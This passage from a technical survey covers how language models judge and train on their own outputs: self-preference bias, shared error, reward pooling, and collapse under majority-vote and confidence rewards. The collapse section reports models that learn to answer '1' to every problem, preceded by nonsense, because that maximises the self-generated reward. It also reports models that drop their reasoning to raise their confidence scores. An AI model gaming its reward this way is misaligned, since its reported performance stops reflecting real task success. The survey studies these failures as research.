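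Later work found that models can recognize some facts that they cannot recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as cures for imaginary diseases, and trained eight models on paraphrases of them. The models consistently learned to tell right statements from wrong ones before they could produce the answers themselves. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly. Checking therefore has an advantage at a stage when a model only partly knows a fact.

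The same pattern appeared in much larger models. When asked for basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When judging its own answers, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers would raise the share of right answers from 50% to 87%, which seems hard to reconcile with gains of under a point on Natural Questions.

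The most likely explanation is the source of the wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues made them by altering correct ones, whereas a self-improvement filter has to reject the model's own mistakes, which should be harder because the model found those answers most plausible. Davidson and colleagues did not test self-improvement methods, so the 87% is best read as an upper estimate. The mix of facts also matters, because checking adds little on facts that a model knows well or has hardly seen.

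Models can also fail to reject answers that have become outdated. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models with a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made a milder version of this mistake with weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A filter that relies on such judgments would let through any outdated answers the model still writes.

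### Models that already check their work

A model may also gain little from judging its own answer because it already checked the answer while writing it. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that judging their own answers helped models less than judging other models' answers. For the reasoning models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, the gain from self-judgement was close to zero. Checking generally helped most on mathematical and logical tasks.

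Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check". These phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. This would explain why Song and colleagues found that self-judgement improved with scale, since their study used older base models. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and a phrase like "wait" doesn't prove that any useful checking took place.

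Asking an unreliable judge several times is a simple way to get better labels from it. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using puzzles in which some people always lie and the rest always tell the truth. The model judged each of its solutions several times. If at least 60% of the verdicts agreed, the solution received that label; otherwise it was discarded. Higher thresholds gave more accurate labels. One round of training on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions raised Gemma 3 4B's score from 31.0% to 40.7%. Training with true labels raised it to 46.6%, so self-judgement achieved about three-fifths of that gain. The 1B model barely improved with self-judgement, from 7.8% to 8.4%.

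### Self-Verified Distillation

Lee and Liang combined repeated judgement with several different checks, and applied the result to reasoning models of the kind that had gained almost nothing in the tests by Lu and colleagues. They started with about 53,000 mathematics questions, 26,000 science questions and 9,000 programming questions, and discarded the answers that came with them. For each question, the method works as follows:

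1. The model writes eight candidate solutions, and a program removes any that are incomplete or lack a final answer.
2. The model reads a candidate without the question and guesses what the question was. It then judges whether its guess matches the real question.
3. The model looks for factual errors, miscalculations and faulty logic.
4. The model judges whether the solution is complete and correct, after working out its own solution for comparison.
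5. The model repeats each of these three checks five times, and a candidate passes only if all 15 verdicts are favourable.
6. The first candidate to pass goes into the training data, and the model is fine-tuned on the collected solutions.

The cascade comes from *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of questions nobody has yet answered. Its checks are meant to rule out false answers rather than prove right ones, and people review the answers that pass. In Lee and Liang's loop, the answers that pass go into training without human review.

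Requiring unanimity makes the filter very strict. If the verdicts were independent, a good solution with a 95% chance of passing each check would pass all 15 only 46% of the time, while a bad one with a 70% chance would pass all 15 only 0.5% of the time. The verdicts are not independent, though, because a mistake that the model never notices passes every check. The fourth step makes this more likely by having the model solve the problem again. The first two checks are useful partly because they test something different.

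Lee and Liang ran most of their comparisons on Qwen3-4B. AIME26 and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and LiveCodeBench is the programming benchmark:

| Training data for Qwen3-4B | AIME26 | HMMT | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.3% | 39.3% | 45.1% | 37.5% |
| No judging | 62.3% | 41.0% | 43.0% | 36.4% |
| Cascade, 1 judgement per check | 61.0% | 44.7% | 46.2% | 39.2% |
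| Cascade, 3 judgements per check | 61.0% | 45.7% | 45.5% | 44.2% |
| Cascade, 5 judgements per check | 69.3% | 46.0% | 49.0% | 41.9% |

With the full cascade, the model gained 10.0 points on AIME26 and 6.7 on HMMT. The 16.7-point gain in mathematics reported in the paper's abstract is the sum of these two gains, and their average is 8.4.

Filtering helped most clearly in programming, where training without any judging made the model worse and using the full cascade made it better. In mathematics, even unjudged solutions improved the model, perhaps because the program had already removed the unfinished ones. Judging therefore accounts for only part of the total gain in mathematics, adding 7.0 points on AIME26 and 5.0 on HMMT.

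The AIME26 figure calls for some caution because the benchmark has only 30 problems, and 10 points is just three of them. The cascade with one or three judgements also did slightly worse than no judging. The HMMT results are steadier. The difference was much smaller on the four mathematics benchmarks that Lee and Liang used to choose between saved versions of the model, where the average gain was 5.0 points with the full cascade and 3.8 without judging.

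Asking the model five times, with the same prompt, whether the solution was correct gave an average gain of 4.9 points on the two competitions, compared with 8.4 for the cascade. This suggests that varied checks work better than one repeated check, as Song and colleagues also found. But some of the cascade's advantage may come from its extra calls to the model. It makes 20 per candidate, because its first check takes two, while the simple prompt makes five.

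Keeping every accepted solution instead of only the first also reduced the average gain to 4.9 points. One reason may be the skew toward easy prompts.

The method also helped the other two models, though less evenly. Qwen3-8B gained 2.7 points on AIME26 and 6.4 on HMMT, while Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, gained about 3 on each. Its largest gain was on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, where its score rose from 16.7% to 26.4%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so it probably learned to format its answers correctly rather than to answer science questions better.

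These gains seem to conflict with the near-zero benefit that Lu and colleagues found for Qwen3. Training cannot fully explain the difference, because Lee and Liang also used the cascade to choose answers from the untrained 4B model, and its AIME26 score rose from 59.3% to 68.0%. That took up to 168 calls per problem, whereas the trained model needs one. Lu and colleagues asked for a single verdict and allowed a quarter as much text per output as Lee and Liang did. They also excluded solutions without a final answer, whereas a cascade can improve the score by rejecting those and moving on to another attempt. Strict judging with many calls may therefore catch errors that a single verdict misses, but nobody has yet compared the two on the same problems.

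## Why models overrate their own outputs

A judge's mistakes would do less harm if they were random, but models tend to err in favour of their own work. The research literature uses names such as "self-bias" and "self-preference" for three different problems:

- **Inflated scores:** the model gives high marks to nearly everything, right or wrong.
- **Self-preference:** the model ranks its own text above equally good text by others.
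- **Shared error:** the model accepts a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake in judging as it made in writing.

These problems damage different filters. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a problem, and two are right. An accurate judge would score the right ones 8 and 7 out of 10, and the wrong ones 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2. One filter keeps every solution that scores at least 7, and another keeps the top fifth, here two solutions.

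| Judge | Kept with a score of 7 or more | Kept in the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2 right, 0 wrong | 2 right, 0 wrong |
| Adds 2 to every score | 2 right, 3 wrong | 2 right, 0 wrong |
| Misses the error in two wrong solutions and gives them 9 | 2 right, 2 wrong | 0 right, 2 wrong |

If a model inflates all its scores by the same amount, a fixed threshold accepts solutions it should reject, but a filter that keeps the top fifth still selects the same solutions. Raising the threshold to 9 would fix the first filter. If the model makes the same error when scoring a solution as when writing it, both filters fail, and no threshold can fix this because the wrong solutions have the highest scores.

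Even the top-fifth rule works only if the scores differ. If the judge added 4 points on a scale capped at 10, both correct solutions and one incorrect one would tie at 10. Choosing two of those three at random would give an average precision of 67%.

The table leaves out self-preference because all ten solutions come from the same model. A bonus for the model's own text would raise every score equally, just as inflation does. Self-preference matters mainly when outputs from several models compete. For example, a 2-point bonus would raise the model's own wrong solution from 6 to 8, above another model's correct solution with a score of 7.

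### Inflated scores

The models that Song and colleagues tested, weak and strong alike, most often gave their own solutions 10 out of 10. An accurate judge would also have given the strong models mostly high scores, so their 10s aren't clear evidence of inflation. But Qwen-1.5 0.5B got only about one in nine GSM8K attempts right, so an accurate judge would have given it far more 1s than 10s. Most models had the same best score threshold for filtering on a given task, so developers may be able to tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

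In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much models overrate their own outputs. They define self-bias as a model's score for its own output minus the output's true quality, averaged over outputs. This measure doesn't show whether a model favors its own work, since a model that overrated everyone's work equally could have the same self-bias.

In the main experiment, six models translated sentences into English from four languages, including Yoruba and Igbo, and then marked their own errors. Each minor error lowered the score by 1 point and each major one by 5, down to a minimum of −25. The models then revised their translations ten times, keeping a revision only if they scored it higher than the previous version. A human rater scored samples of the Yoruba translations from before and after the revisions. GPT-4's bias, the average amount by which its scores exceeded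 the human rater's, grew from 8.1 points to 14.6, and Gemini's grew from 9.6 to 17.6, while the translations did not measurably improve.

The bias also grew when a model chose the best of several translations by its own scores. For Llama 2 7B, it rose from 8.8 points with a single translation to 20.9 with the best of 32. Uniform inflation can't explain this, because choosing among equally inflated scores would leave the bias unchanged. The model must have overrated some translations more than others, and picking the top score tends to select the ones it overrated most. Random scoring errors would have the same effect, so the growth isn't proof that the model favours its own work. Either way, a top-fifth rule is less safe with real judges than with the uniform inflation in the example.

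### Early evidence of self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarize news articles and then choose between pairs of unlabelled summaries. If two models agreed about quality, their preferences for their own summaries would sum to 100%. For example, if one model's preference were 60%, the other's would be 40%. The sum exceeded 100% for every pair of models, so at least one model in each pair favoured its own summaries. The test can't identify which one, because it has no independent measure of quality.

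The models could also recognize their own writing to some extent. GPT-4 distinguished its summaries from those of other models and people 73.5% of the time. Training on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and across the trained versions, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that recognition causes the preference, but note that a correlation can't prove it. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

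A familiar style may matter even if the model doesn't recognize the text as its own. Xu and colleagues had three models paraphrase another system's translations. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations, but all three models' bias rose once the text was in their own words. The bias rose mainly because paraphrasing made the translations worse, while the models rated the changes as improvements.

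### Are a model's own answers simply better?

A strong model should prefer its own answers to a weak model's, because its answers are usually better. Studies since 2025 have tested whether this explains models' preference for their own outputs by adding a measure of quality.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven judge models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on questions with checkable answers. They analysed the cases where exactly one of the two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still preferred it 86% of the time.

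These figures are compatible because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one of the two. Suppose its answer is right in 95 out of 100 such cases. If the model prefers its own answer in all 95, and in four of the other five, then 96% of its self-preference is justified, but it has missed four of its five errors. A filter needs to catch those errors, so the 86% matters more here than the 97%. Writing out reasoning before the verdict lowered the 86% figure.

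For open-ended requests, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdict of three outside models as the standard. It measured self-preference by subtracting the win rate that this panel gave a model from the win rate that the model gave itself. By this measure, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated its own responses when comparing them with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Although it preferred its own 52.3% of the time, the panel preferred them 54.5% of the time. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human raters on only 74 of 100 comparisons.

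Against the same opponent, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct overrated itself by 41.7 points. This could reflect poor judgement rather than favouritism. A judge that chose at random would give itself a 50% win rate, so if its true win rate were 8%, its apparent bias would be 42 points. Style probably explains part of the bias in other small models. When an outside model rewrote both sides' responses in one attractive style, the bias of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

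Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether a model favours its own answers because it wrote them or because it is a poor judge. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how strongly the judge still favoured it. They then replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge favours the replacement just as strongly, authorship can't explain the preference.

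Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control. For news summaries, the task in the study by Panickssery and colleagues, the result reversed, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior ones. Some self-preference remained, mostly in larger models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, Llama-3.3-70B favoured its own wrong answers 23 points more than other models' wrong answers. Reasoning before the verdict did not reliably reduce self-preference under this control, and often increased it in Qwen models.

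In some tests, newer models also accept their own failures more readily than those of other models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) asked judges whether programs would pass particular unit tests, then compared the verdicts with the real results. Dividing each judge's false acceptance rate on its own failures by its rate on unrelated models' failures cancels out general leniency. The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1 for Gemma 3 27B.

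GPT-5 was still the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It would have the same ratio if it accepted 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own. Difficulty may also contribute, since GPT-5's failures are probably on harder tests than those of weak models. However, Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty.

On a different benchmark, which checks whether responses follow simple instructions such as avoiding commas, a majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. The choice of families matters because judges can also favour models that belong to their own family or behave like them, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

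Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested self-preference using outputs that had no writing style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200, then scored all the sets from 1 to 7. Seven gave their own sets higher scores on average. But Kimi K2.6, which had the largest gap at 1.09 points, also received some of the highest scores from nearly every other judge. When Chae and colleagues excluded two judges that barely distinguished between sets, and controlled for quality and each judge's strictness, the average self-preference fell to 0.003 points.

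Telling a judge that a set was "your own selection" had a much larger effect, raising the score by about 0.4 points compared with the label "another language model", whether or not the label was true. In a self-improvement loop, labelling every candidate this way would inflate all the scores, so it seems better not to name the author in the judging prompt.

### Shared error

Much of the apparent self-preference thus comes from poor judging of difficult questions, but the wrong answers a model accepts for this reason still enter the training data. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in reinforcement learning, where a model's confident mistakes can earn rewards and become more likely.

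They use three measures of reward bias. Let r be the reward that a candidate receives in training, r* the reward that a correct checker would give it, and r̃ the reward that the model that wrote it would give on its own. Then

- noise = average of |r − r*|
- coupling = 1 − average of |r − r̃|
- skew = (total under-reward / total over-reward) − (share of right candidates / share of wrong candidates)

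Noise measures how far the rewards are from the truth, and coupling measures how closely they follow the model's own judgments. A negative skew means the errors favor wrong candidates more than random errors would.

On the earlier question B, a model gave the right answer four times, one wrong answer five times and another wrong answer once. In this example, it also answers an easy question correctly all ten times. A majority vote rewards five wrong candidates on question B and withholds the reward from four right ones, so nine of the 20 rewards are wrong and the noise is 0.45. The coupling is 1 because the model's own votes set every reward. Since 14 candidates are right and six are wrong, random errors would affect about 2.3 right candidates for every wrong one. The actual ratio is 4 to 5, or 0.8, which gives a skew of about −1.5.

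Tan and colleagues tested which kind of bias does the most harm by corrupting correct rewards for arithmetic problems in controlled ways while training a small Qwen model. More noise slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. At the same level of noise, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones, because it pushes the model toward a wrong answer instead of only weakening the push toward a right one. Coupling strengthened good updates when the majority was right and bad ones when it was wrong.

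### Pooling the rewards of several models

The remedy that Tan and colleagues propose, called RLER, makes the rewards depend less on any one model's errors:

1. Two versions of the model each write eight solutions to a question.
2. The system pools the 16 solutions and finds the most common answer.
3. Each solution's reward is a mixture of a vote, which gives 1 for matching that answer and 0 otherwise, and the share of the pool that gave the same answer as the solution. The vote counts for more when the two versions are confident.
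4. The system trains on fewer of the majority solutions when confidence is low.
5. Each version trains on different questions, which keeps their errors from becoming too similar.
6. After training, the system merges the two versions into one model.

The mixture is useful because neither kind of reward is always better. On question B, rewarding each answer by its share lowers the noise from the vote's 0.9 to 0.5. But on question A, where the right answer won the vote and the wrong answers were scattered, the vote has no noise and the shares have a noise of 0.36.

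Tan and colleagues compared RLER with other rewards by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and testing it on six benchmarks:

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's own verdict | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Each answer's share of the samples | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Confidence (Intuitor) | 33.7% | 48.3% |
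| Votes on two wordings (Co-Reward) | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Pooled rewards (RLER) | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Reference answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER came within 1.4 points of training with reference answers and beat Co-Reward by 2.2 points, which the paper's abstract gives as a relative improvement of 6.2%. Using the model's own verdicts as the reward roughly halved its accuracy. Lee and Liang obtained gains from self-judgement, but they used stricter checks and filtered the data before training, so the model could not learn to exploit its judge.

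Pooling can correct an error only if some of the models don't make it. Both versions build on the same model, so they can inherit the same misconceptions. When the pooled majority was wrong, the noise was 65.5% across all solutions and still 50.5% among those RLER selected for training. Models from different families might share fewer errors, but the final merging step wouldn't work for models with different architectures.

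### When self-trust is warranted

A model's rating of its own answer is useful if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Phalod (2026) tested this in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* with five models on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Each model chose an answer and then judged whether it was true. Phalod compared this self-check with a signal that takes less computation, the total probability that the model gives to the text of its chosen option relative to the other options.

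The figures below are the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Model | ARC, self-check | ARC, answer probability | TruthfulQA, self-check | TruthfulQA, answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Phi-2 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
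| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

On ARC, the self-check worked well for three models. Keeping the half of Qwen2.5-7B's answers with the highest self-check scores would cut the error rate from 39.8% to 12.1%. The other two models answered about 28% of the ARC questions correctly, barely better than guessing among four options, so it isn't surprising that their self-checks failed.

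On TruthfulQA, the self-check was worse than the answer probability for every model, and keeping the top half of Qwen2.5-7B's answers would lower the error rate only from 47.1% to 35.1%. TinyLlama's self-check tended to score wrong answers above right ones, so a filter based on it would make the data worse. Changing the prompt to frame the check as an audit raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's figure from 0.55 to 0.62.

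Shared error would explain the contrast, since a model that has learned a misconception will probably choose it as an answer and then judge it correct. Phalod offers a similar interpretation but cautions that the two sets differ in other ways. The study doesn't cover answers a model writes freely, or judges that reason before giving a verdict.

Trusting a model to judge its own outputs seems most justified on tasks where the model is already fairly accurate and its mistakes are occasional slips rather than consistent errors. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that accuracy in answering correlated with accuracy in judging, at 0.71 to 0.90 across three tasks. But a model with high average accuracy can still miss most of its own mistakes, as Qwen2.5-72B did in mathematics.

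The direct test is to measure how often the model accepts its own wrong answers on a labelled sample from the intended task. The sample needs to be large because only wrong answers count towards this rate. A model with 90% accuracy would need about 1,000 labelled questions to produce 100 wrong answers, and a measured acceptance rate of 20% would still have a margin of error of about 8 points.

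## What repeated training on internal signals does

Unlike reference answers, internal signals change with each round of training, because the votes, confidence scores and verdicts come from the model that the previous round produced. Error rates measured before training therefore describe only a metric-free filter's first round.

### How voting sharpens a model

He and colleagues derive what repeated training on majority votes does to the answers to a single prompt. Let π_old be the model at the start of a round and π_new the model at the end. The round maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from π_old:

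average of r(y) − β × KL(π_new ‖ π_old)

The reward r(y) is 1 if output y ends in the majority answer and 0 otherwise. KL measures the distance between the two models, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot raise the total. This means that r(y) − β log(π_new(y)/π_old(y)) has the same value for every output, which gives

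π_new(y) = π_old(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Z cancels when we compare majority outputs with all the others. If m is the total probability of the majority answer, then

new odds m/(1 − m) = e^(1/β) × old odds m/(1 − m)

With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Suppose a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, and the right answer comes a close second:

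| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common wrong answer | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Right answer | 35% | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| All others | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% |

He and colleagues call this process sharpening. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so if the right answer had started at 40% and the wrong one at 35%, the same three rounds would have raised accuracy from 40% to 93%. The result therefore also guarantees improvement on every prompt where the model's most common answer is right. Averaged over prompts, single-attempt accuracy should approach the starting model's majority-vote accuracy. For the small Qwen model that Liao and colleagues tested on AIME, it would rise from 7.7% to 19.2%.

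### What the derivation assumes

The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes. It also assumes that each update covers some minimum fraction of the distance to the optimum, since real training takes one small step at a time. He et al. checked both assumptions by training on each of four mathematics problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. On all four, the majority answer stayed the same, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% in 50 steps.

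Most of their other runs used only eight samples per vote. In the example above, if the other answers are too scattered to win, the right answer would win outright in about 36% of first-round votes and tie with the wrong one in another 16%. Luck in the early rounds could therefore affect which answer takes over on a close question.

The derivation also measures the penalty from the latest model, so the penalty resets each round. If it were always measured from the original model, the wrong answer in the example would stay at 64% no matter how long training continued. In practice, measuring from the original model would help only with a much stronger penalty than developers normally use. He and colleagues used no penalty in their default runs, and adding one with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. At that strength, the formula allows the odds to grow by a factor of e^200, a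 number with 87 digits.

Other internal signals sharpen the model at different speeds. EMPO rewards each answer by its share of the samples, so the wrong answer in the example gets a reward of 0.40 and the right one 0.35. One round with β = 1 would raise the ratio of the wrong answer's probability to the right one's from 1.14 to 1.20, whereas a majority vote would raise it to 3.11. Rewarding the average log-probability of an output's tokens raises each output's probability to a power greater than 1, which also favours outputs that were already likely. He and colleagues give only a proof sketch for these signals, and it does not cover self-certainty, which can be high even for an improbable output.

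Experiments on single problems mostly fit the theory. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, the model became more certain of the answer it already favoured, whether right or wrong. On the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Training on many problems together can raise accuracy more than the theory predicts. On one small set of competition problems, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority-vote answers raised its single-attempt accuracy to 68.1%. According to the theory, the limit should have been close to 50.8%, the accuracy of a majority vote among 1,024 answers from the untrained model. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one can change the majority answer to another. Some of the gain may also come from learning to finish and format answers.

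Training on many problems can also do much worse than sharpening alone. Sharpening would leave the model confident in both its right and wrong answers, with accuracy near that of the original vote. It would not make the model forget how to solve problems it used to get right.

### Collapse to a single answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on its own majority votes, with 32 samples per problem, and compared it with a model trained on reference answers. The three training sets were about 12,000 MATH problems, 919 older AIME problems, and DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems.

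At first, training on votes and training on reference answers gave similar results. Accuracy on three other sets of competition problems roughly doubled, and on MATH and the older AIME problems, voting essentially matched the best results from reference answers. On DAPO, the model trained on votes peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy that reference answers gave, and then collapsed. Each step used 16 problems, so at its peak the model had seen at most slightly more than half of the set. Training on MATH also led to collapse, but only after more than two passes through the data.

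During the collapse, agreement among the samples jumped while accuracy fell. By step 1,200, the model responded to every problem with a few unrelated words or symbols, followed by the answer 1. One response consisted of the word "espionage", a dash and the answer.

This behaviour earns the highest possible reward because if every sample answers 1, the majority answer is 1 and every sample matches it. A model that ignores the problems can therefore earn the same reward as one that solves them reliably. Shafayat and colleagues argue that on difficult problems, ignoring the question may be easier to learn. The reward also depends only on the final answer, so the model is not penalised for writing nonsense before it.

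Training on fixed labels removes this shortcut. Shafayat and colleagues computed the majority answers once, before training, and treated them as reference answers. Training was much more stable and gave similar accuracy. A model that always answered 1 would earn a reward only on problems where the original vote was 1. The fixed labels still contain the original model's mistakes, but they no longer change when the model's answers do.

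Training on fixed labels can still fail. In a deliberately extreme test, He and colleagues sampled answers to 1,024 problems once and performed 1,024 updates on those answers and their rewards. Agreement reached 100%, and accuracy on three benchmarks fell to zero. Shafayat and colleagues kept sampling new answers from the current model, which may explain why their results differed.

### Different signals, different failures

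He and colleagues compared five internal signals on the DAPO problems, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base and tuning the settings for each. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tested four confidence signals on 6,753 programming problems, with a small model already trained to write long reasoning. Three of the signals were the same:

| Signal | Mathematics (He and colleagues) | Programming (Jin and colleagues) |
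|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline | Not tested |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline | Much shorter outputs |
| Sequence probability | Very short answers | Not tested |
| Average log-probability | Repetition | Much shorter outputs |
| Token entropy | Repetition | Much shorter outputs |
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | Not tested | Much shorter outputs |

The average log-probability per token led to repetition, although He and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens would probably reduce sequence probability's bias toward short answers. For example, if a solution has 100 tokens with a geometric mean probability of 0.80, adding 100 tokens of repeated text at 0.99 each raises the mean to 0.89 without improving the solution.

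In the programming study, outputs shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. All four signals were averages, so shortening an output did not in itself raise the reward. The frequency of words associated with reasoning also fell by more than half. The model had probably learned to leave out the exploratory passages where its uncertainty was highest, although Jin and colleagues did not test this directly.

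Confidence methods raised accuracy at first. Training on token entropy reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench at step 30, compared with 15.4% at step 100 for GRPO with real tests. But none of them kept improving, and accuracy under self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

Jin and colleagues also found that training on confidence raised the confidence scores of right and wrong programs alike, and that the two sets of scores overlapped more than they did for a model trained with real tests. For a filter with a fixed threshold, both a and b rise and the difference between them shrinks, so confidence becomes less useful for identifying which programs work.

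Starting with a confidence reward and then switching to tests did not help either. After 50 steps of self-certainty and 40 steps of GRPO with tests, accuracy was 15.1%, about the same as tests alone. Switching from self-certainty at step 105 gave only 12.0%. Token entropy did less damage, and switching from it at step 105 still gave 14.8%.

### How soon collapse comes

He and colleagues conclude that collapse depends on the model's prior knowledge "rather than engineering choices". Their tuning results support the weaker claim that engineering choices affected when collapse happened but rarely prevented it. With majority voting, performing 64 small updates on each batch of answers, instead of one update on the whole batch, caused collapse within 20 steps. With the most stable settings they found, collapse came at around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

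Using more samples per vote also caused earlier collapse. Runs with 32 samples collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the full pass of about 270 steps. Extra samples, meant to make labels more reliable, do identify the model's most likely answer more accurately, but they also train the model toward that answer more consistently.

Stability also depends on the starting model. Under majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A version of the small Qwen model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 stayed stable, with more than 80% of its rewards agreeing with the reference answers. But the same version collapsed when Jin and colleagues trained it on programming problems with confidence rewards, so a model that is stable with one signal and subject may be unstable with another. Larger models were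 not more stable in He and colleagues' comparisons, where Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than the 1.7B model.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found wide differences between models trained on the same signal. They trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems in mathematics, science or graph puzzles. Majority voting produced lasting improvement only in a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, and only on the mathematics and science problems. A general Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved on science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, although it had been one of the two most stable signals in the comparison by He and colleagues, which covered only one pass through the data and may have been too short to show the problem.

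Rahman and colleagues suspected that the failing models were weak at reasoning to begin with. When they trained Llama with reference answers on eight problems, its reward rose quickly, but its written reasoning often did not support its correct answers, according to a language-model judge. Llama's outputs were also more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety does not explain the failure.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems with worked reasoning before starting the majority-vote training. This made the later training effective, while fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not. Training on 52 billion tokens of extra mathematical text beforehand made the gains larger. The worked reasoning came from outside the model, and Rahman and colleagues kept only examples with correct answers. Llama could therefore learn from its own votes only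 after training on a large amount of externally checked data.

Briefly training a model until it collapses may help developers decide whether to use it as a starting model. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting also gained more from training with reference answers, and He and colleagues estimate that this test uses 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They say the test needs no reference answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct, which they measure against reference answers. Without those, a developer would have to look for another sign of collapse, such as the model giving the same answer to different problems.

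### Repeated rounds of self-judgement

Self-judgement can stop helping long before the model collapses. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters write solutions to GSM8K problems, judge each one as right or wrong after reasoning, and train on the solutions they accepted. They repeated this for several rounds. The generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. With the one-word check, the 7B model's gap nearly disappeared after a single round.

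The gap can be zero even when the model has not solved the task, because filtering also gains nothing on prompts that the model always gets wrong. Sharpening moves the model toward answering each prompt either always correctly or always incorrectly. The judge may also become unable to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, because the mistakes that remain in the training data are those it accepts.

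The range of problems the model could solve also narrowed. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k.

Song and colleagues looked for the cause of this loss by changing the judge. Pass@k at large k did not fall when they filtered the 7B model's solutions with reference answers, but it fell much as before even when the stronger 72B model judged them. The likely cause is the wrong solutions that both model judges accepted. But Zhu and colleagues saw a similar loss in reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, so accepting wrong solutions can't be the only cause in every training method.

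### Small and easy training sets

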